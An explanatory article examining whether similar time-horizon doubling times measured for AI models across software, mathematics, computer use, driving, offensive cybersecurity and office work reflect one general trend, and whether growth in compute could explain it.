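# Do similar time-horizon doubling times across domains reflect one general trend in AI?

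## What is a time horizon, and what does its doubling time measure?

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly 50% chance of completing a task that takes a competent professional two hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software work in 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates is now often cited in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

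On that chart, the horizon of the best models grows by a roughly constant factor each year. The usual summary of this growth is the doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. Researchers have since calculated horizons for other domains, which are kinds of work with their own tasks, such as competition mathematics, cybersecurity or operating a computer through its screen. Most of the doubling times fall between about two and seven months, although the horizons differ by up to a hundredfold. The similarity could come from a single trend in AI, or from how people choose benchmarks and calculate horizons. Which explanation is right greatly affects forecasts for the domains where AI lags.

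### From timed tasks to a curve

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. Percentages from different benchmarks have no common scale, and benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) instead uses the time humans take to complete tasks, in order to place both GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the far more capable systems of 2025 on one scale.

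Their suite had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a target of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

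Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. They had no usable timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves. These measured or estimated times are the human baselines.

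The models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, with software around them that let them run commands and see the results. Every run counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance. Success rates fell fairly smoothly as human time rose, so for each model they fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, which in base-2 logarithms reads:

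P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β is how fast the model's odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and equals one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time, as the definition requires. The fitting procedure estimates h and β from the human times and the model's pattern of successes.

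For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, a 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives a success probability of σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer and gives σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The success rate therefore falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer. The length at which this model succeeds 80% of the time is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold difference that Kwa and colleagues measured on real models.

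### What the number does and does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row does not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split the work between them. By long tasks, METR means ones whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

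The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as over attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently predicts difficulty well across the whole suite but poorly for any particular task.

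The horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. METR's baseliners had no prior familiarity with the tasks, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A model's success on those changes was consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The length of a "two-hour task" therefore depends on who is doing it, and a horizon measured against specialists in one domain is not directly comparable with one measured against newcomers in another.

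### Ability, difficulty and the exam

Fitting this curve is similar to item-response theory, an older statistical method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers on an exam. The ability is called latent because the examiner sees only the answers. A question has high discrimination if students just below a certain ability nearly always fail it and students just above nearly always pass, and low discrimination if strong and weak students do almost equally well.

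Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR instead ties difficulty to something outside the exam, human time. They write the model's log-odds of success (the number that goes into σ) as α − β log₂ t, where α is the model's latent ability, β is the slope, and t is the human time. At the horizon h, the log-odds are zero, so log₂ h = α/β.

A doubling time therefore depends on β as well as on how fast ability grows. With β = 0.6, a model's ability must rise by 0.6 for its horizon to double; with β = 0.3, a rise of 0.3 is enough. If success falls off more steeply with task length in one domain than in another, identical gains in ability will produce different doubling times. Two domains could also have the same doubling time while ability grew at different speeds.

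### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the growth rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. They used frontier models, meaning models that beat every earlier one when they were released. Otherwise, a cheap, small model released late would make the line less steep, even though the best available AI had not become worse. If the line rises by g doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/g months.

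The endpoints give a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six and a half months. The line through all the frontier models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) because o3 lies above the line.

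A time horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. That factor is 1.5 for a doubling time of 20 months, 3.3 for seven months, 8 for four months and 64 for two months. Doubling times that seem close can therefore imply very different growth. If two domains started with the same time horizon and one doubled every two months while the other doubled every seven, their horizons would be about twentyfold apart after a year. Whether two doubling times are close enough to count as matching depends a good deal on how far ahead one wants to forecast.

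Unlike horizons, doubling times are unaffected by errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor. If every human baseline in a suite is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, which shifts the whole trend line up by one doubling without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly say they trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis of METR's data, supports this. It found that changes in the treatment of human times move doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times can shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if the error grows or shrinks with task length, the doubling time is wrong too, because the short horizons of early models are then off by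 a different factor from the longer horizons of later ones.

### How fast the software trend is now

The seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is best treated as a historical figure rather than the current rate. Kwa and colleagues already suspected an acceleration, and found a doubling time of 143 days when they used only models from 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. The disagreement over 2024 shows that a trend line fitted to a handful of models gives only a rough estimate.

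In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. Since 2023 it was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite, and since 2024 it was 89 days. The "four months" often quoted for recent progress therefore matches the trend since 2023, while the trend since 2024 is closer to three months. Part of the speed-up came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

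By then the models were also becoming too capable for the task suite to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

METR has since built a suite of harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, adds that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This makes the working-week figure less certain, but it casts less doubt on the doubling time unless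 the errors are larger for longer tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

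### Why should unlike domains share a rate?

The method does not require horizons to grow exponentially, let alone at similar speeds in different kinds of work. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, fitting the success curves does not involve release dates, which are used only to draw the trend. The similarity between domains is an empirical finding, and it is reasonable to ask what explains it.

Two time horizons can have similar doubling times for a simple mathematical reason that reveals nothing deep about AI. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, although the 80% horizon is about five times shorter. If β stays roughly constant from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a roughly fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at about the same rate. Two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill would also have similar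 doubling times, even if their human times were on different scales.

Competition mathematics and clicking through a web page don't look much alike. For a real common cause to make their time horizons double at the same rate, some shared input would have to raise ability in both. The obvious candidates are growing computing power, a general ability that many kinds of task draw on, and training methods that developers apply across domains. Even then, equal gains in ability would produce equal doubling times only if success fell with task length at about the same rate in both domains.

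An adequate explanation should be testable and should account for both the similar doubling times and the hundredfold gaps between domains' time horizons. If a common input determines the doubling time, progress should speed up in all domains at about the same time when that input grows faster, and a domain chosen without AI in mind should have a doubling time similar to the others. If the similarity comes from measurement, it should weaken when researchers time the tasks differently or choose benchmarks by another rule. A common input could also give most domains roughly similar doubling times while the choice of benchmarks hides the exceptions.

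## How similar are the doubling times measured in different domains?

The seven-month doubling time could have been specific to software and closely related work, so in July 2025 METR's researchers looked at other domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* converts scores from nine existing benchmarks into time horizons. These benchmarks had public scores for many models and at least some information about how long the tasks take people.

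### METR's nine benchmarks

The comparison covered programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench), bug fixes in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), competition mathematics (MATH, and practice papers for the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). It also covered operating a desktop or a website (OSWorld and WebArena), answering questions about videos (Video-MME) and Tesla's driver-assistance software. Many public scores were a single percentage for a whole benchmark. For these, METR had to assume a slope β and used the average from its own software suite.

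The human times varied widely in quality. For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged the times that two experts had recorded for each question. For SWE-bench Verified, it used OpenAI's annotations of how long a fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. Such an engineer would work faster than the newcomers in METR's own suite. The OSWorld and WebArena times came from recordings of people doing the tasks.

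The human completion times for mathematics and programming puzzles came largely from Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote both METR studies. He timed himself on 28 MATH problems and solved 24 of them. For LiveCodeBench, he based his estimates on similar puzzles he had done when preparing for job interviews, which took him about 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard.

The AIME has 15 questions and a three-hour limit. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided each question's time by the chance that a strong student would answer it correctly. This chance ranged from 98% for the first question down to 10% for the last. On those assumptions, the last question takes about 24 minutes but counts as a four-hour task. The division makes some sense, since 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten strong students get wrong. But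 it makes the mathematics horizons depend heavily on a guess about how often strong students answer correctly.

METR's own suite is better, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 version use an expert's time estimate instead of a usable set of timed attempts.

### What METR found

In programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. The practice AIME papers were at the fast end, with a doubling time of about three months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a recent doubling time of about four months. Software was evidently not an outlier, at least among text-based tasks with checkable answers.

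As of March 2025, horizons for computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but rising at a similar rate. METR put the lag at about two years. This is consistent with a doubling time of about four months, since closing a fiftyfold gap takes between five and six doublings. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of a sample of failures, which suggests that imprecise mouse control kept the horizon short. METR doubted that this could explain the short horizon on WebArena, where an agent can read the text that underlies the page.

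The computer-use rate is one of the least certain in the study. METR had only overall scores and could not estimate the slope. The tasks are also short. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer computer-use benchmark, cites a median human time of 112 seconds for OSWorld and a human completion rate of only 72%. METR's estimates for long computer-use tasks were therefore almost entirely extrapolated.

Driving required a different method, in which METR counted an hour of driving without the driver having to take over as success at an hour-long task. METR took the average distance between takeovers from a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers, and converted distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). The 50% horizon is the time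 at which this chance falls to one half, which is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. The driving horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

That is much slower than anything else METR measured, but it describes one company's product. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon.

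METR could not get a usable time horizon for video understanding. Its only proxy for human time was video length, which barely affected the models' success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That would imply a 50% horizon of over 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark's longest videos last an hour. Video length can also overstate human time, because a person can skip through an hour of footage to answer a question about it. On a second benchmark of 3,000 questions, METR counted only the parts of each video relevant to the question, and again found little or no relationship between length and success.

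### Three estimates for cybersecurity

Three groups have since estimated doubling times for offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the research himself, reported a doubling time of about five months in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). He used METR's 50% threshold and 552 tasks, ranging from one-line terminal commands to hacking competition problems that took the first team up to 25 hours to solve. He gave each model one attempt per task and limited agents to 15 or 25 tool calls on the competition tasks, whereas later studies limited tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. He guessed how long most tasks take humans with help from an AI model, and he fitted the trend to only seven models, none released between March 2022 and June 2024.

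Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a better-resourced study in 2026. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months for frontier models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. Ten security professionals helped to calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. The study used a 50% success threshold and a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When Lyptus raised the budget to ten million tokens, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The larger budget alone therefore produced nearly two doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

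The Lyptus study looks more like a continuation of the first study than an independent check on it. It uses the same five sets of tasks and adds CVE-Bench and CyberGym, the two Peters had announced for a follow-up with a colleague.

The third estimate comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses its own tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, at 80% success and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

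AISI could not tell whether those two models mark a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons. The 4.7-month figure changes little when any one model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Human experts had timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates for the rest.

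One institute's estimate of annual growth rose from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold within three months. Many differences between domains are no larger than this change.

### Newer estimates for other kinds of work

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) for ten successive best models from June 2023 to February 2026. The benchmark has only 17 tasks, and nobody has timed a human on any of them. The post instead uses guesses from four language models about how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores, and these sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark creator's own guesses for three tasks were three to eight times lower. Using them to correct the language models' guesses raises the doubling time only to 5.7 months, but lowers the time horizon of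 Claude Opus 4.6 from 38 hours to between five and 13.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study and covers office work. It tested 41 models on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, in fields including management, sales and law. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings and reported how long the tasks take. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which frontier models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The doubling time was 2.4 months when answers had to match the quality of an average worker, and 1.6 months when they had to be superior.

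This doubling time is shorter than almost any estimate for software, even though the models' success rate rose quite slowly, from 60% to 70% in 15 months on tasks of an hour and a half. The doubling time is short because success in this data falls only slightly as tasks get longer. Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the software data of Kwa and colleagues. Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44, which is enough to offset a 43-fold increase in task length, or more than five doublings. With the software slope of 1.08, the same improvement would offset only a 2.6-fold increase, and the doubling time would be about 11 months.

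Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Workers' errors in reporting task length could have flattened the curve somewhat, but the researchers calculate that a typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The 2.7-month figure accurately describes the data, but it does not show that AI is improving faster at office work than at programming.

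In other domains, researchers have measured AI performance but not doubling times. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but a trend can't be estimated from one model on one task. In biology, *BixBench3*, a benchmark of computational research tasks, may eventually help. *BixBench3* (2026) describes the field's existing benchmarks as generally short, made up of factual questions or isolated analyses. A newer set contains 129 genomics problems estimated to take 10 to 40 hours each. Estimating a trend would require tasks of intermediate length, with results from both old and new models.

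A computer-use benchmark now includes the long tasks that METR lacked. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the short, narrow tasks of its predecessor with complete professional workflows across several applications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, gives a median human time of about 1.6 hours for the 108 tasks, about 50 times as long as in the original. But Epoch AI reports the percentage of tasks that agents complete in full rather than a time horizon, so the growth rate for computer use still comes from tasks that take people about two minutes.

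The table below gives the main estimates. Unless otherwise noted, the horizons are for 50% success and for the best models at or near the end of the period.

| Domain | Source | Period | Horizon | Doubling time | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR | 2023–2025 | 4.8 hours | 4.3 months | Timed attempts for most tasks |
| Programming, mathematics, science questions | METR | To mid-2025 | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months | Annotations, one author's timings and guesses |
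| Computer use | METR | To early 2025 | 40–100 times shorter | Similar | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Driving (Tesla) | METR | To mid-2025 | Not comparable | 20 months | Distance converted to time |
| Video questions | METR | To mid-2025 | None usable | None | Length of video |
| Cybersecurity | Peters | 2019–2025 | 6 minutes | 5 months | Mostly AI-assisted guesses |
| Cybersecurity | Lyptus, via Clark | 2019–2026 | 3.2 hours | 9.8 months; 5.7 from 2024 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
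| Cybersecurity | AISI | Late 2024–February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months | Timed for over a third of tasks |
| Machine learning | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 2023–2026 | 38 hours | 4.8 months | Guesses by language models |
| Text-based office work | Mertens and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 1.5 hours at 60% (start of period) | 2.7 months | Workers' own reports |

### Exponential, similar or equal?

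The claim that these domains share a trend could mean that time horizons grow exponentially in every domain, that the doubling times fall within one range, or that they are equal. The evidence is strongest for exponential growth and weakest for equal doubling times.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The case is strong for software, where METR reports that an exponential fits the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. Several of the other series cover little more than a year, and many different curves look exponential over so short a time. The comparison also excludes domains without a usable horizon, such as video, so they provide no evidence for or against exponential growth.

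Whether the rates fall within one range depends on how wide a range one accepts. Most of the recent estimates are between two and seven months, with driving as the clear exception. If two domains started with equal time horizons and one doubled every two months while the other doubled every seven, their horizons would be a hundredfold apart after about 19 months. That is as large as the widest gap METR found between computer use and the leading domains.

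Estimates for software, machine learning and cybersecurity are fairly close together. METR's doubling time for software since 2023, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes in days, is 4.3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. The WeirdML estimate of 4.8 months and AISI's of 4.7 are inside that interval, and the Lyptus estimate of 5.7 is just outside it. If two time horizons started equal and doubled every 4.3 and 5.7 months, it would take nearly ten years for one to become 100 times as long as the other. But these domains overlap, since all consist largely of writing and running code, and METR's software suite already contains machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Contest mathematics, office work and driving have less in common with software, and their estimates of about 3, 2.7 and 20 months are much more scattered.

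Equal doubling times would be hard to establish even if they were real. According to METR's January note, the usual error in a single horizon is about a factor of two in either direction, and larger for recent models. Suppose a domain's horizon doubles three times in a year, so that its true doubling time is four months. If the last model's measured horizon is twice the true value, the series will show four doublings, or one every three months. If it is half the true value, the series will show two doublings, or one every six months. Errors shared by all the models would distort the estimate less, but with a series this short, most of the differences in the table could be noise.

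The rates still differ when measured over the same periods. Since 2019, METR's software horizon has doubled every 6.4 months and the Lyptus cybersecurity horizon every 9.8 months. For models since 2024, the doubling times are 2.9 and 5.7 months. AISI found a much closer match from late 2024 onwards, at 80% success: 4.2 months for METR's software tasks and 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks. The choice of success threshold, starting date and models can evidently determine whether two neighbouring domains appear to have similar doubling times.

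A single old model can also greatly affect the measured doubling time. The Decoder reports that GPT-2 starts the Lyptus cybersecurity series with a horizon of 30 seconds, whereas its horizon on METR's software tasks was two seconds. Had the cybersecurity series also started at two seconds and ended at three hours, its doubling time would have been between six and seven months, close to the software figure. Much of the apparent difference in long-run speed therefore depends on how well GPT-2, a model from 2019, handled very easy tasks.

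The remaining agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they mostly test the same models. GPT-2 and o3 appear in the METR, Peters and Lyptus series. *WeirdML Time Horizons* includes GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which METR has also measured. If a company releases an unusually strong model, every series that includes it will steepen at that point. The series can therefore show that successive models improved on many kinds of task, but they are not independent measurements of how fast AI improves.

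Tesla's driving software improved far more slowly than the other systems in the table, and it is the only one that is not a general-purpose language model or an agent built on one. This single case is weak evidence, because driving differs from the other domains in many other ways and the data come from volunteers. But driving is also the only domain here whose progress did not depend on the same few model releases.

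## Would growth in computing power make every domain double at the same rate?

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train or run a model. It is the most obvious input shared by domains as different as programming and office work. A developer usually trains one large model and sells it for all of them, so extra compute could raise ability in many domains at once. Researchers also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. Compute has grown exponentially for years, which could explain why horizons have too. But whether the doubling times are equal depends on how strongly the horizon in each domain responds to compute.

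### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord offers a simple model of why long tasks are hard. An agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. A long task is then a chain of steps in which one failure ruins the whole. If each step fails with probability ε, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)^n, or roughly e^(−εn) when ε is small. It falls to one half at

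H = ln 2 / ε

steps, which is about 0.69/ε. An agent that fails on one step in 100 has a horizon of about 69 steps. Halving its failure rate doubles that. The driving horizon in METR's comparison comes from the same formula, with drivers' takeovers as the failures.

The model fits METR's software data fairly well. Ord fitted exponential curves to the success rates of six agents, and they matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curves while using one free parameter instead of two, though he ran no formal test. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), and Ord considers the difference small enough to be noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas the model predicts about three times,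 so success probably declines more gradually with task length than a pure exponential would.

A constant failure rate fits individual tasks less well. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at tasks near its horizon, it would succeed eight times in a row on only one task in 256, but METR found that it did so on about a third. Ord allows that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and points out that averaging over their failure rates gives a curve with a longer tail. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which at a constant failure rate would mean 6% at 12 hours, yet their success rate there was above 20%. A similar mixture of strong and weak participants might explain this, or people may be better at recovering from their mistakes.

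*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the chain of steps directly. Models were given a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models in the same family lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their first-step accuracy had almost no room to improve. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a short benchmark, but in Ord's model it doubles the horizon.

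However, the failure rate in these experiments was not constant. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's history, the model made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the problem. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Changing how a model was trained and run therefore lengthened the horizon far more than a modest increase in size would have.

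### From compute to a doubling time

The following derivation is an illustration, not an established law. Suppose the failure rate in a domain falls as a power of compute C:

ε = k × C^(−a)

The constant k reflects how hard the domain is, and the exponent a is how strongly the failure rate responds to compute. Substituting this into the formula for the horizon gives

H = (ln 2 / k) × C^a

If the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power a, and compute doubles every D months, then the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(at/D) in t months and doubles every D/a months. Differences in difficulty between tasks would not change this doubling time, as long as extra compute lowered the failure rate on all of them by the same factor.

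With compute doubling every six months, a horizon proportional to compute raised to the power 1.5 doubles every four months. With an exponent of 1, it doubles every six months, and with an exponent of 0.3, it doubles every 20 months, which is the doubling time for Tesla's driving software.

The constant k affects the horizon but not the doubling time. If computer use had the same exponent as software but a k fifty times larger, its horizon would always be a fiftieth as long. Growth in one shared input can therefore explain both exponential growth in every domain and ratios between horizons that stay the same for years.

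Equal doubling times also require equal exponents, which growth in compute does not guarantee. Extra training might remove most of the errors in a domain with plentiful examples but only a few where examples are scarce. If two domains had exponents of 1.5 and 0.3, the ratio between their horizons would grow more than fivefold every year. Most measured doubling times fall between two and seven months, and even that range corresponds to exponents from 3 down to about 0.86.

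### How fast is compute growing?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Other measures of compute have grown at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists separate figures for the two largest independent developers and for the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as raw speed.

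| Quantity (all from Epoch AI) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

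Epoch AI's dashboard has no separate figure for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in reinforcement learning explains why horizons lengthened faster in 2024 and 2025 although total compute did not grow faster. A stage that takes up 1% of a training budget can grow tenfold while the whole budget rises by only 9%. Such growth can't last long, and the post predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

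The compute used to run models also affects their horizons. In the Lyptus cybersecurity study, a fivefold larger token budget lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon 3.4-fold, so the horizon grew as the token budget raised to a power of about 0.76. This result covers one model in one domain, but it means horizons can rise because evaluators and customers let models work for longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold, so this source of growth may be getting scarcer.

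### Why the historical trends cannot settle it

In a 2025 study of compute slowdowns, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker observed that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. But many other things grew over the same years. A company with more revenue buys more chips, hires more researchers and pays for more training data. The chips let the researchers run more experiments, and the better models that result bring in more revenue.

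When every input grows exponentially, each one is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and so is any weighted sum of those lines. From 2019 to 2025, the software horizon doubled about 1.8 times a year, while training compute doubled about 2.3 times. These rates fit a model in which the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.76 and nothing else contributes. They also fit one in which the power is 0.45 and better algorithms make up the difference. Revenue would fit the horizon trend too. *METR Time Horizons* notes that both were recently growing about tenfold a year, but says this is probably a coincidence.

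Better measurements of the other inputs would help, but the current ones are poor, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly another factor of ten. Much of this apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. If so, progress across domains is less closely tied to a shared input, because a developer can buy data for programming without buying any for operating a computer.

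The inputs also changed together when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months.

### Comparing models of different sizes

One way around the problem is to compare models that differ in compute but not in training method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, much as METR did in its comparison of domains. For Llama they used METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

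As training compute grew about 10,000-fold, the time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The exponents were fairly similar across families and benchmarks. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single shared exponent explained 95% of the variation in log horizons within each combination of family and benchmark.

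This is direct evidence for the missing part of the compute account, but the exponents could differ more than the 95% suggests. Suppose half the combinations had an exponent of 0.35 and half had 0.55, with no noise. A shared exponent of 0.45 would still explain 95% of the variation, because each exponent is only 0.1 away from it. Yet if the doubling time were five months in the half with the higher exponent, it would be nearly eight months in the other half. We also can't infer the exponent for driving from two families of language models.

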